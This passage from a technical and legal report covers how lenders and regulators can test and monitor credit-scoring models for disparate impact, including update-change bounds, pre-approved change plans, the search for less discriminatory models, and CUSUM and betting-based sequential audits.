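| Approved by the new version | 2,420 | 290 |

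The update changes only 98 of 4,600 decisions, but it lowers the ratio from 0.833 to 0.799, just below four-fifths. The new version may still be more accurate. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) warns that an updated model can refuse people the old one would have approved, even if it is more accurate on average.

The lender should decide in advance how much change it will accept. If an update exceeds that limit, the lender should hold the release and run a full fairness test, with confidence intervals and the other measures. Whatever the result, it should record both versions, the applicants it used, the counts in each direction, the limit and who approved the release.

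### How far an update can move the ratio

A group's approval rate can change only if the update changes decisions in that group:

New approval rate = old approval rate + share newly approved − share newly refused

Share of decisions changed = share newly approved + share newly refused

Neither share can be negative, so the difference between them cannot be larger than their sum. On the same applicants, therefore:

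|new approval rate − old approval rate| ≤ share of decisions changed

If 2% of control decisions and 3% of protected decisions change, the control group's approval rate must end between 58% and 62%, and the protected group's between 47% and 53%. The ratio of the protected group's rate to the control group's could then be as low as 0.47 ÷ 0.62 = 0.76 or as high as 0.53 ÷ 0.58 = 0.91. It reaches these extremes only if all the changes within each group go the same way.

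A lender that has counted the changes in each direction can calculate the new ratio exactly. The bound helps when the lender knows only the totals, for example because an outside company runs the model and reports how many decisions changed but not which way. The bound also limits the gap among people who would repay, which nobody can calculate directly. On the earlier assumptions, 450 protected applicants would repay and 270 of them got loans. If 18 decisions change, between 252 and 288 of the 450 will get loans, or 56% to 64%. The same arithmetic for the control group gives 65% to 70%. The 7.5-point gap could therefore become anything from 1 to 14 points.

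The lender can also set a limit on changed decisions before releasing an update. If no more than 1.1% of decisions change in each group, which is 6 in the protected group and 44 in the control group, the ratio on these applicants cannot fall below 0.80. The lender has to count changes in each group separately. If it knew only that 98 decisions had changed in total, all of them might be new refusals of protected applicants, and the ratio could be as low as 0.56.

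The bound is exact only for the applicants the lender scored. If 18 of 600 decisions change in the sample, the share among similar future applicants could plausibly be between about 2% and 5%, and it could differ more for applicants from a new region.

An update that changes no decisions can still be unlawful. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a study in which two credit-scoring models made identical predictions, although gender influenced one and the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. Counting changed decisions would not distinguish the two models, so the lender also needs to check the inputs for disparate treatment.

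### Small updates that add up

Suppose the example lender retrains every month, and each new version approves three fewer protected applicants from the same sample and changes nothing else. Each update alters 0.5% of the protected group's decisions, which is within the 1.1% limit. After four updates the lender approves 288 of the 600 and the ratio is exactly 0.80. The fifth update lowers it to 0.79. After a year the lender approves 264 and the ratio is 0.733, although every release passed its test.

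To prevent this, the lender should compare each new version with both its immediate predecessor and the last version that had a full fairness test. It should run all three on the same recent applicants. If it no longer has the fully tested version, it can add up the shares of decisions that each update changed, provided it measured them on the same applicants. The sum is an upper limit on the total change, but it can exceed the actual change because it counts an applicant twice if one update refuses them and a later one approves them again.

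A developer can also estimate in advance how unstable the decisions will be. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* suggests checking, when first training the model, how much equally accurate models disagree. If they disagree about many applicants, later updates are likely to change many decisions.

Comparisons that depend on repayment are harder, because the lender has to infer a small change in error rates from limited data. Ceross and Zhu tested how often auditors reach the right conclusion when they compare an updated model with a frozen original. At a margin of 0.5 percentage points, correct conclusions rose from 78 to 376 between their two set-ups, but wrong ones also rose, from 3 to 43. Thirteen of the wrong conclusions were that updating had reduced a disparity when it had not.

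### Auditing updates that do not exist yet

Before a lender updates its model, an auditor may want to know whether the update would change the audit's result. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, treat this as a mathematical problem. The auditor has a sample of applicants with the current model's decisions and a description of the models the lender might adopt next, but cannot see the current model. The auditor measures the size of the approval gap, whichever group it favours.

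An earlier method by Yan and Zhang required the updated model to give the same answers as the old one on the audited cases. Ajarra and Basu object that this pins the model down so tightly that the owner can hardly change it. They instead define the set of updates that preserve the audited property, which they call the prospect class:

Prospect class = all permitted models whose approval gap is within ε of the audited model's gap

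The tolerance ε is the largest difference from the audited gap that the auditor will accept. If no permitted model matches the audited gap exactly, the closest one becomes the reference. For the example lender, with a gap of 10 points and a tolerance of 1 point, the prospect class contains every permitted model with a gap between 9 and 11 points. This excludes a model that cut the gap to 4 points but includes one that approved 30% of control applicants and 20% of protected applicants, even though its ratio is only 0.67. A regulator adopting this idea would want to permit any model that is no worse, and would have to choose the measure carefully.

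The set of permitted models is *weakly auditable* if, for any tolerance and any accepted risk of error, a finite sample is enough for the auditor to find one model that preserves the gap. It is *strongly auditable* if the auditor can find exactly the models that preserve the gap.

Any finite list of permitted models is auditable in both senses. For weak auditing, the necessary sample is on the order of:

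(18 ÷ ε²) × ln(8 × number of permitted models ÷ accepted risk of error)

With 1,000 permitted models, a 5-point tolerance and a 5% risk of error, the test requires about 86,000 applicants. Doubling the number of models adds only about 5,000, but halving the tolerance quadruples the total. The example lender has only 4,600 applicants a quarter. Even a 5-point tolerance would be too loose for most purposes.

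Most kinds of model form an infinite set, since a weight can take any value. For these sets, Ajarra and Basu define the "SP dimension", which measures how many patterns of approval across the two groups the models can produce. They prove that a set is weakly auditable if and only if its SP dimension is finite, and that the sample needed grows in proportion to it. The SP dimension is never larger than the VC dimension, the standard measure of a model type's flexibility. For example, if a lender approves applicants on one side of a straight line drawn through two features, such rules can approve or reject three suitably placed people in eight ways, but only five of these differ in how they treat the groups.

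If the VC dimension is infinite, no finite sample is enough for either kind of audit, because such models can reproduce any set of decisions on the sample while treating everyone else completely differently. The sample therefore gives no information about the gap in the wider population. Ajarra and Basu point out that practical models have a limited number of parameters and so a finite dimension. But that dimension may still be so large that no lender has enough applicants for an audit.

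They tested the method on criminal justice and student records, replacing a simple model with a neural network or a random forest (many decision trees combined). With 1,000 cases, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 points on the first dataset and 0.8 on the second. Both errors exceed their tolerance of 0.5 points, although they describe the errors as below it.

The proofs also assume that all applicants come from one fixed population, so they cover changes in the model but not in the people it scores. A lender that has already built its update doesn't need this theory, because it can run the new version directly. The theory is more useful to a regulator deciding which future updates to allow. The more narrowly the regulator defines the allowed updates, the less data an audit needs.

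### Changes approved in advance

Regulators of medical devices already approve some updates in advance. Under the US FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker of a device that uses AI can submit a plan for later changes along with the device. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan contains the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. After the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release the changes it covers without a new submission for each one. Some modifications still need a new submission, according to Mondaq's legal summary, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

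The European Union's AI Act, which classes credit scoring as high-risk, has a similar rule. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, and pass another after a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Recital 128* exempts changes to a system that keeps learning in use if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. The Act's Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, adds the condition that the provider described the changes in the technical documentation. The recital refers to systems that adapt automatically, so a lender whose staff retrain the model each month and decide whether to release it may not qualify for the exemption.

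A fairness plan for the example lender could follow the FDA's three parts. The planned modifications would be monthly retraining on newer loans, with the same inputs, training goal and cutoff. A new input or a new region would need separate approval. The method would specify:

- the groups, the measure and how the lender estimates race;
- which recent applicants the lender scores, and the tested version it compares each update with;
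- a limit for each release and another for the total change since the last full test;
- what happens if an update exceeds a limit, for example that the old version stays in use.

For the impact assessment, the lender could rerun last year's updates and report how many decisions each one changed. The plan would also need an expiry date, because its limits may not suit later applicants who differ from those in the sample.

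Fairness is harder to cover in such a plan than a device's accuracy. The maker of a diagnostic device can check its results against confirmed diagnoses, but a consumer lender often has only estimates of race and never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A regulator's approval would also give a lender less protection than it gives a device maker, because a refused home loan applicant could still sue. In an employment case, each use of a model can give rise to a new disparate impact claim. The FTC, which now argues that balancing outcomes by race is itself discriminatory, might object to a rule that makes a release depend on group results. The idea is more likely to be tried by a state regulator or in a settlement with a lender.

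### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A release test compares an update with the version before it, so it cannot show whether the lender could have built a fairer update. Many models can predict repayment about equally well but reject different applicants, which researchers call model multiplicity. Retraining is a good time to look for a less discriminatory alternative, because the lender is already building and comparing models. In their interviews, Black and colleagues asked whether companies search for such alternatives at each stage of building a model or only at the end, and whether the team has a set amount of accuracy or money it may give up. Examiners could usefully ask lenders these questions too.

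The simplest method is to train many models and choose the one with the smallest disparity. Suppose equally accurate models have approval gaps that follow a bell curve around 10 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The smallest gap would average about 9.2 points among 10 models, 8.7 among 100 and 8.4 among 1,000, so each additional model reduces it by less. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes that a company stop when the expected benefit of training another model falls below a threshold based on its cost. The company has to estimate that benefit because it cannot observe it.

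The rule assumes a fixed dataset, so the lender has to start a new search when it retrains on new loans. It should also test the model it selects on applicants it did not use in the search, because the smallest gap found in one sample is probably due partly to chance.

Relman Colfax searched for alternatives to Upstart's model by using an optimisation program to find combinations of inputs that reduced disparities while largely preserving accuracy, then adjusting the training settings. It would recommend an alternative only if the model passed normal validation checks, performed about as well as the existing one, and did not create or significantly worsen meaningful disparities for other groups.

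To decide what counted as performing "about as well", the monitor used Upstart's own error score, where lower is better. It measured the existing model's score on five separate portions of the data and found that the average had a standard error of 10 points. Any alternative within 10 points of the existing model was acceptable, because the existing model's own score could easily vary by that much. The monitor then focused on two alternatives:

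| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Adverse impact ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |
| Loans accepted by applicants | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

The profit figures assume that the existing model's predictions were exactly right, although the monitor found that the model overpredicted defaults. Model 2 was as good as the existing model at identifying people who would default, while Model 4 missed more of them. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2 if Upstart had not replaced the model that both alternatives were based on.

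### The dispute over lost accuracy

Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but rejected the 10-point standard, arguing that its business depends on banks and investors who are very sensitive to accuracy. It also objected to the monitor's statistical method, which measured how much the existing model's score varied and accepted any alternative model whose score fell within that range. Upstart instead tests the two models on the same portions of data and measures the difference between them directly.

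Upstart has the better argument about whether one model is less accurate than another. Some portions of the data are harder for both models to predict, and comparing the models directly removes that effect. The monitor's range also depends on how much testing the lender does. With the 15 portions that Upstart uses, the range would shrink to about 5 points, and Model 2 would barely fall within it. With enough testing, almost no alternative would qualify.

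The monitor's argument about the effects of Upstart's standard is stronger. Developers optimize the existing model for the chosen score, so a fairer alternative will usually score slightly worse. A lender that rejects every alternative with a worse score will rarely adopt one, and the monitor warned that testing could become "window-dressing". Upstart said its own approach could substantially reduce approval disparities, but the monitor did not verify this.

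A fixed tolerance based on the lender's own behaviour would avoid both problems. Some lenders rebuild a model only if its accuracy falls by more than 5% on later data, and the monitor noted that such a lender can hardly reject a smaller loss when the purpose is fairness. Upstart usually replaces its model only if the new one improves the error score by at least 1 point, so it should accept an alternative that is less than 1 point worse. Model 2 would have failed this test by 3.8 points, so the monitor would have needed evidence that Upstart tolerates larger losses elsewhere.

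The two sides also disagreed about when to use Upstart's newest search method. Upstart accepted the monitor's threshold and looks for alternatives when a group's ratio is below 0.90. But because of the cost, it planned to use the newest method for approval disparities only below 0.80, unless the model also overpredicted defaults for the protected group. The example lender, at 0.833, would get the older method. The monitor recommended using the newer one below 0.90 if Upstart found it effective.

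The legal basis for the monitor's standard has since weakened, because the new Regulation B omits the comment that the standard relied on. Under that comment, quoted in Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, a lender could break the law if its business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by means with less disparate impact. For home loans, it remains unsettled how well an alternative must serve the lender's interests. Under HUD's 2013 rule, the test is whether another practice could serve those interests, while some courts have required the alternative to be "equally effective".

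### What a fairer model costs

Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, measured this loss of accuracy on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. The study used AUC as its measure of accuracy, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

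The study's abstract gives a ratio of 0.58 and then reports that mitigation raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by 1.1 points, or 0.011, but these figures come from different models. The 0.58 belongs to a neural network with an AUC of 0.792. Alcarva applied the mitigation to a simpler logistic regression, giving some applicants more weight in the training data. This raised its ratio from 0.67 to 0.85 and lowered its AUC from 0.734 to 0.723. If the lender was using the neural network and switched to the fairer logistic regression, the ratio would rise from 0.58 to 0.85, but the AUC would fall by 6.9 points.

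Other parts of the study raise doubts about the ratios. Alcarva estimated group membership from surnames and postcodes and says the models did not use it as an input, but the logistic regression's published weights include it. A ratio of 0.67 with the reported gap of 5.7 points implies that the lender approved about 17% of one group and 12% of the other. About 85% of borrowers repaid, so a model that approved so few people would be right about a third of the time at most. Alcarva reports 78.5% accuracy, which is possible only if the accuracy and the ratio come from different cutoffs.

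## Monitoring between formal tests

Testing each update before release catches disparities that a lender's own changes would cause, but not those that arise when the applicants change halfway through a quarter and the lender has released nothing. The lender could calculate its ratio and approval gap every month, but an ordinary significance test is meant to be used once, and repeating it makes false alarms more likely.

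### False alarms from repeated tests

Suppose a model approves two groups at the same rate, and the lender tests it each month on that month's applicants. If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If the lender instead retests all the data gathered so far each month, the tests share data and the chance is lower, roughly 20% after twelve months, but it keeps rising as long as testing continues.

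The usual correction, dividing the 5% false-positive allowance by the number of tests, works only if the analyst knows that number in advance. For monitoring with no end date, the analyst can halve the allowance each time, using 2.5% for the first test and 1.25% for the second. By the twelfth test the allowance is about 0.001%, so only a very large disparity would be statistically significant.

In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) tried both the uncorrected and the halving approach on credit default, census and health insurance data. The uncorrected tests sometimes found real unfairness sooner than any other method, but only at settings where they also flagged a fair model more than half the time. The halving approach was usually slow.

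### Adding up small deviations

Control charts come from factories, where engineers track a measurement such as the width of a bolt to see whether a machine has slipped. The simplest type, the Shewhart chart, signals when a single reading falls outside fixed limits, so it can miss a small change that persists. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the small deviations:

New total = max(0, old total + reading − baseline − allowance)

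The baseline is the normal reading, and the allowance is a deviation too small to matter. The chart signals when the total reaches a chosen threshold. The total cannot fall below zero, so good months cannot push it low enough to hide a later problem.

Suppose the example lender charts its monthly approval gap with a baseline of 10 points, an allowance of 2 and a threshold of 12. Each month it has about 200 applicants from the protected group and 1,333 from the control group, so chance typically moves the gap by 3.8 points.

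| Month | Approval gap (points) | Gap minus baseline and allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 17 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 14 | 2 | 7 |
| 6 | 17 | 5 | 12 (alarm) |

No month reaches two standard deviations above the baseline, but months 4 to 6 together trigger the alarm. The chart's total was last at zero in month 3, which puts the change at roughly month 4, so the lender should look first at what happened around then.

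A lower threshold detects changes sooner but produces more false alarms. By a standard approximation, this chart would give a false alarm about once every 14 years if the gap stayed at 10 points, and would take 3.7 months on average to detect a rise to 16 points. With a threshold of 8, the average delay would fall to 2.7 months, but false alarms would come about every four years.

Those figures apply only if the lender knows its baseline exactly. If it estimates the baseline from eight months of data, the estimate will typically be off by 1.3 points. An estimate 2 points too low would cause a false alarm about every 19 months instead of every 14 years. An estimate 2 points too high would increase the detection time from 3.7 months to 6.4.

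Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) found the same weakness in simulations for *KAISEN*, an audit method for clinical risk models. They generated patients for 16 diseases, three times each with different random numbers, for a total of 48 runs. In each run, CUSUM tracked a gap in error rates between patients with commercial insurance and those who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Each reading covered 1,200 patients. Eight readings set the baseline, and after the twentieth the researchers began to make the model miss more of the ill patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid. They set the alarm threshold at four, six or eight times the standard deviation of the baseline readings.

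| Threshold (standard deviations) | Changes detected, of 48 | Average delay when detected (readings) | False alarms | Readings per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 | 1.46 | 59 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 | 2.50 | 27 | 21 |
| 8 | 38 | 2.87 | 11 | 52 |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 8 cut false alarms by four fifths but increased the number of patients the degraded model scored before an alarm from about 1,800 to 3,400. This increase understates the drawback of the stricter setting, because the average delay excludes changes that the chart never detected.

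The errors were also concentrated in particular runs, which the averages don't show. At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three sets of random numbers, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another, which had the noisiest baseline. Because the method ties the threshold to that noise, the threshold was highest in the set where the change was hardest to see. Roy and colleagues therefore decline to recommend a default threshold. They advise choosing an acceptable false alarm rate in advance, setting the threshold on data from the population where the model is in use, and repeating this when that population changes. A lender would have the same problem if it reused a threshold from its credit card business for car loans. All the patients were synthetic, so the study is evidence about the chart and not about any hospital.

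The master's thesis *Towards Fair ML* (Kruyt, 2023) compared CUSUM with other charts and with sequential tests on synthetic data containing 13 kinds of bias. CUSUM and two sequential tests did best, and Kruyt recommends combining methods. But each additional method adds its own false alarms, so a lender that combines methods needs a stricter threshold for each.

A chart like the one above detects only increases in the gap. If the lender's usual gap is 10 points, CUSUM uses 10 points as the baseline, even if a gap that size is already unlawful. To detect a gap that breaches a standard, the lender has to replace the baseline with the standard.

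### Testing by betting

Chugg and colleagues offer a test that an auditor can check after every application without raising the false alarm rate. They describe it as a game. A sceptic who doubts that the model is fair starts with a score of 1 and bets on each new pair of decisions before seeing them. For each pair, made up of one control applicant and one protected applicant:

Multiplier = 1 + bet × (control decision − protected decision)

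New score = old score × multiplier

An approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. With a bet of 0.2, the score grows by 20% if the lender approves the control applicant and refuses the protected one. It shrinks by 20% in the opposite case and stays the same if both get the same answer. When the score reaches 20, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the two groups have equal approval rates.

The limit of 20 keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%, however often the auditors look. If the approval rates are equal, wins and losses are equally likely, so the multiplier averages 1 whatever the size of the bet. If auditors ran this game on many fair models, each stopping as soon as the score reached 20, their final scores would average no more than 1. Scores can't be negative, so if more than 5% of the audits stopped at 20, those audits alone would pull the average above 1. This bound is called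 Ville's inequality, and it holds only if the auditor fixes each bet before seeing the decisions it applies to.

For the example lender, with approval rates of 60% and 50%, the probabilities for each pair are:

| Control applicant | Protected applicant | Probability | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | Refused | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 1.2 |
| Refused | Approved | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.8 |
| Same decision | Same decision | 0.50 | 1 |

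Multiplying scores is the same as adding their logarithms, so the logarithm of the score grows by an average of 0.30 × ln(1.2) + 0.20 × ln(0.8) = 0.0101 per pair. It has to grow by ln(20), which is about 3.0, so the score should reach 20 after about 300 pairs. That is half the protected applicants in a quarter, or six to seven weeks. The wait varies a great deal, but the score would reach 20 within the quarter about nine times in ten.

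The best bet for these approval rates is 0.2. At 0.1 the test would take about 400 pairs, and at 0.4 the score would tend to shrink, because the losses would outweigh the more frequent wins. An auditor who does not know the rates cannot choose the best bet at the start, so Chugg and colleagues begin with a bet of zero and adjust it after each pair using the results so far. In practice, the test therefore takes longer than 300 pairs. Matching also leaves 3,400 of the lender's 4,000 control applicants unused. Another version of the method compares average decisions in batches, so the auditor can use all of them.

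The test would have helped the examiners of the national bank whose third model version approved far fewer protected applicants than the other three. With a bet of 0.2, a score kept from the start of the year should have reached 20 about 70 pairs after the third version arrived, about halfway through that version's quarter.

The law rarely requires exact equality, so Chugg and colleagues also describe a test for gaps above a chosen tolerance. An auditor can adapt the idea to the four-fifths rule by multiplying the control decision by 0.8 before subtracting the protected decision. The score then does not grow on average if the ratio is 0.80 or higher. This test is much slower. If the true ratio were 0.75, the score would need about 2,700 pairs to reach 20, more than the lender's 2,400 protected applicants in a year.

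Chugg and colleagues add an optional last step for an audit that ends before the score reaches 20. The auditor draws a random number between 0 and 1 and rejects if the score is at least 20 times that number. A model with a final score of 8 would have a 40% chance of failing. The step keeps the 5% guarantee and detects more real disparities. However, two auditors with identical data could reach opposite conclusions, so it suits research better than enforcement.

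### A change after a long fair period

A betting score can fall well below 1 while a model is fair. Suppose the example lender approves 60% of both groups for a quarter. If the auditor keeps betting 0.2, the score shrinks by about 1% per pair and ends the quarter near 0.003. If the approval rate for protected applicants then drops to 50%, the score takes about 880 pairs to reach 20, instead of the 300 it would take starting from 1. After a fair year, reaching 20 would take more than another year.

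Adjusting the bets reduces the problem, because the bet shrinks towards zero while the groups fare equally. But the adjustment method is designed to do about as well as the best single bet for the whole record, and even that bet is a compromise between the fair period and the unfair one.

| Method | No fair period | After a fair quarter (600 pairs) | After a fair year (2,400 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
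| Constant bet of 0.2, alarm at 20 | 300 pairs | 880 | 2,630 |
| Best single bet, chosen with hindsight, alarm at 20 | 300 pairs | 590 | 1,000 |
| Score never allowed below 1, alarm at 200 | 450 pairs | 450 at most | 450 at most |

Chugg and colleagues prove that their test will eventually detect a gap that opens and stays open. They say the delay is the same, "up to constants", as when no fair period comes before the gap. But their bound is on the total time since monitoring began, so a constant factor allows the delay after the gap opens to grow with the length of the fair period. They also warn that the test may miss a gap that opens and later closes.

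The last row of the table uses the same idea as CUSUM's reset at zero. Before each pair, the auditor raises any score below 1 back to 1:

New score = max(1, old score) × multiplier

A model's past fairness then no longer delays detection. But a fair model's chance of ever causing an alarm can now exceed 5%, because each reset allows another false alarm. With the limit still at 20, a fair model would cause a false alarm roughly every 2,000 pairs, or every ten months for the example lender. With a limit of 200, false alarms would be nearly ten years apart, and detection would take about 450 pairs.

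A lender that updates its model on a known schedule can use a simpler method, starting a new score with each version and dividing the 5% among them. With four versions a year, a score would have to reach 80 to raise an alarm, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 1.25% per version and 5% for the year. If an update lowers the protected group's approval rate to 50%, the score should reach 80 after about 435 pairs, within the quarter. A change that starts shortly before the next update would leave too few pairs to detect it, so the lender would also need the resetting score.

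### Correct at each step or at all steps

A betting score can show that a gap exists but gives only an indirect idea of its size. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, built monitors that update an interval for the gap after every decision. They distinguish two guarantees:

- **Correct at each step:** at any one moment chosen in advance, the interval contains the true value with 95% probability.
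- **Correct at all steps:** with 95% probability, the interval contains the true value at every moment, including all future ones.

The first guarantee is much weaker than it sounds. Henzinger and colleagues give the example of an interval around the average of a fair coin's tosses. After any given number of tosses, the interval has at least a 95% chance of being right. But if the tosses continue forever, it is certain to be wrong at some point, because the average occasionally strays further than the interval allows. An auditor who checks every day and reports the worst day therefore needs the second guarantee. The first is enough for an examiner who commits in advance to checking once, on a fixed date such as 31 December.

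The stronger guarantee requires wider intervals. Cano and colleagues give formulas for a single approval rate that does not change:

Margin at each step = √[ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ 2t]

Margin at all steps = √[1.1 × (2 × ln(π × ln(t) ÷ √6) + ln(2 ÷ δ)) ÷ t]

Here t is the number of applicants and δ is the accepted risk of error, for example 0.05. After 600 protected applicants with a 50% approval rate, the margin is 5.5 percentage points if the monitor's guarantee holds for each step separately and 12 points if it holds for all steps together.

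For the approval gap, Henzinger and colleagues pair the groups' decisions much as the betting test does. By their formulas, the interval around a measured gap of 10 points would exclude zero after about 740 pairs with the weaker guarantee and 3,700 with the stronger one. The betting test needs about 300 with the best bet. The intervals need more pairs partly because they allow for the most variable decisions possible, and the stronger guarantee must also hold at every step, however long monitoring continues.

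They tested their monitors on a simulated bank. In the simpler version, an applicant from one of two groups arrives, the bank approves or refuses the loan, and an approved borrower repays or defaults. The monitor receives each event. It took 13 millionths of a second per event to update its estimate of the approval gap between the groups, and about 22 millionths for the approval gap among applicants who would repay. Its intervals were centred on the true values. The experiments used only the monitors that are correct at each step.

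In the harder version, the monitor received each applicant's group and the decision, but not the credit score or the other hidden conditions that affected who applied next. It therefore also required knowing how quickly the influence of the system's past fades. Cano and colleagues explain why with two coins, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. If someone tosses one coin and only rarely switches to the other, the long-run average is half heads, but an observer who saw only the first stretch would confidently report a strong bias.

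For the simulated bank, the researchers could supply only a very cautious limit on this memory, about 170,000 steps. After 700 million steps the estimate had nearly settled, but the interval still covered every possible value of the gap. Narrowing the margin to 10 points would have taken about a trillion observations, which the example lender would need millions of years to collect. Better limits on the system's memory would shorten that time considerably, but an examiner should ask for the width of a monitor's interval before relying on its central estimate.

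Both versions assume that the bank's underlying probabilities never change, so neither covers a lender that retrains its model. Cano and colleagues describe a monitor that can track changing approval rates if the observer knows how much each past decision shifts the rate. It subtracts the known shifts, estimates the starting rate and adds the shifts back. Few lenders could specify these shifts for their own applicants.

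### What an alarm depends on

All of these methods need each applicant's group, which most consumer lenders can only estimate. If the labels are wrong, the 5% guarantee applies only to the groups as labelled. Mislabelling like that in the earlier example, which turned a true ratio of 0.75 into a measured 0.84, would delay or prevent an alarm, and checking more often would not help.

Monitoring between formal tests requires a complete log of decisions in order, with the model version and cutoff for each one. If a lender's log leaves out applicants rejected by a preliminary check, the monitor tests only the later stage. An auditor without access to the log could send test applications to the model instead. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) describes a method that submits cases from a fixed pool one at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough. Because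 the pool is fixed, this method can detect a change in the model but not a change in who applies.

Monitoring the gap between groups among people who would repay also requires repayment outcomes, which arrive late or never. *FairCanary* (Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson, 2022) avoids the need for outcomes by comparing the groups' scores. It sorts each group's scores from lowest to highest, divides them into equal-sized bands, and subtracts one group's average from the other's in each band. This can reveal a disparity that the current cutoff hides. In the paper's example, about 95% of both groups get a favourable result at one cutoff, but a slightly different cutoff gives rates of 60% and 90%. The method still needs group labels, and it cannot show whether a difference in scores reflects a real difference in repayment.

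As with ordinary tests, checking several groups or measures raises the chance of a false alarm. Running five betting scores and rejecting when any one reaches 20 gives up to a 25% chance of a false alarm. Requiring a score of 100 instead restores the 5% limit, as does rejecting only when the average of the five scores reaches 20.

A statistical alarm is not a legal finding, so a plaintiff would still have to go through the usual steps of proof. The example lender would trigger the basic betting test within weeks even though its ratio meets the four-fifths rule. The test pairs applicants by order of arrival, not by qualifications, so it cannot show why the lender treated them differently. An alarm is more useful for choosing which weeks and which model version to examine, and the lender should decide in advance who will examine them.

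As with a single test, there may be no alarm only because there were too few data. A lender that wants evidence that the ratio is above 0.80 can reverse the bet, so that the score grows when it is. The score would reach 20 after about 300 pairs if the true ratio were 0.95, but it would need about 6,000 pairs, or two and a half years of applicants, if the ratio were 0.833. If the ratio changed during that time, a score of 20 would be evidence only that the ratio had been above 0.80 at some point.

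## Deciding when new evidence is due

A monitoring alarm can go off at any time, but a lender also needs a rule for when its next full fairness test is due. Some laws set the date by the calendar, and others tie it to changes in the system. Some researchers would tie it to measured changes in the market or in the people a system scores. As of December 2026, none of the rules compared here requires the example lender to run a fairness test by a particular date, so it has to write its own schedule or accept one in a settlement.

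### New York City's annual audit

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that plays a leading part in hiring and promotion decisions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since 5 July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and notified candidates. An independent auditor divides each race and sex group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The law sets no pass mark for these ratios. Employers who violate the law can be fined $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

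Anyone can check whether an employer has met a calendar rule, and the employer cannot put off the audit by arguing that nothing has changed. But the city's rule limits the age of the audit but not the age of its data. Employers may leave particular periods out of the data if they disclose the choice, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Suppose an employer used applications from 2022 for its audits in both July 2023 and July 2024. The annual deadline alone would still let it screen candidates in June 2025, when the newest data were two and a half years old.

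In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the year before. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have stopped using their tools, missed the deadline or posted the new report somewhere obscure.

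The reports also make a poor historical record. Some employers posted the new audit at the old web address, which erased the previous one. Without version numbers, the researchers could not tell whether a changed ratio meant that the software had changed. Most reported ratios were above 0.80, but 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Where a report gave the number of these applicants, the researchers calculated how low each ratio could be if all of them belonged to the group in question. On that extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.80, compared with 28% if the applicants with missing data resembled the others.

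For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers could not call the other employers violators, because each employer judges for itself whether the law covers its tool. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers with identical software can have different duties.

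Not publishing an audit may also cost less than publishing one with a bad ratio. The fine of $1,500 a day comes to at most $547,500 a year, while the published audit could help someone bring a much larger discrimination claim.

The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. When the staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached DCWP.

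DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and now has a bigger budget, more staff and a research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees. Most of the audit law's failures come from its scope and enforcement, so more frequent audits would not fix them. A regulator that copied the annual deadline would do better to also limit the age of the data, require version numbers and keep its own copies of all old reports.

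### Colorado and the European Union

Colorado's 2024 artificial intelligence act, as Liu summarises it, called for an impact assessment when an organisation first used a high-risk system, every year after that, and within 90 days of a "substantial modification". The example lender would score about 600 protected applicants before the assessment of a harmful update fell due. A release test would take place before the update scored any applicants.

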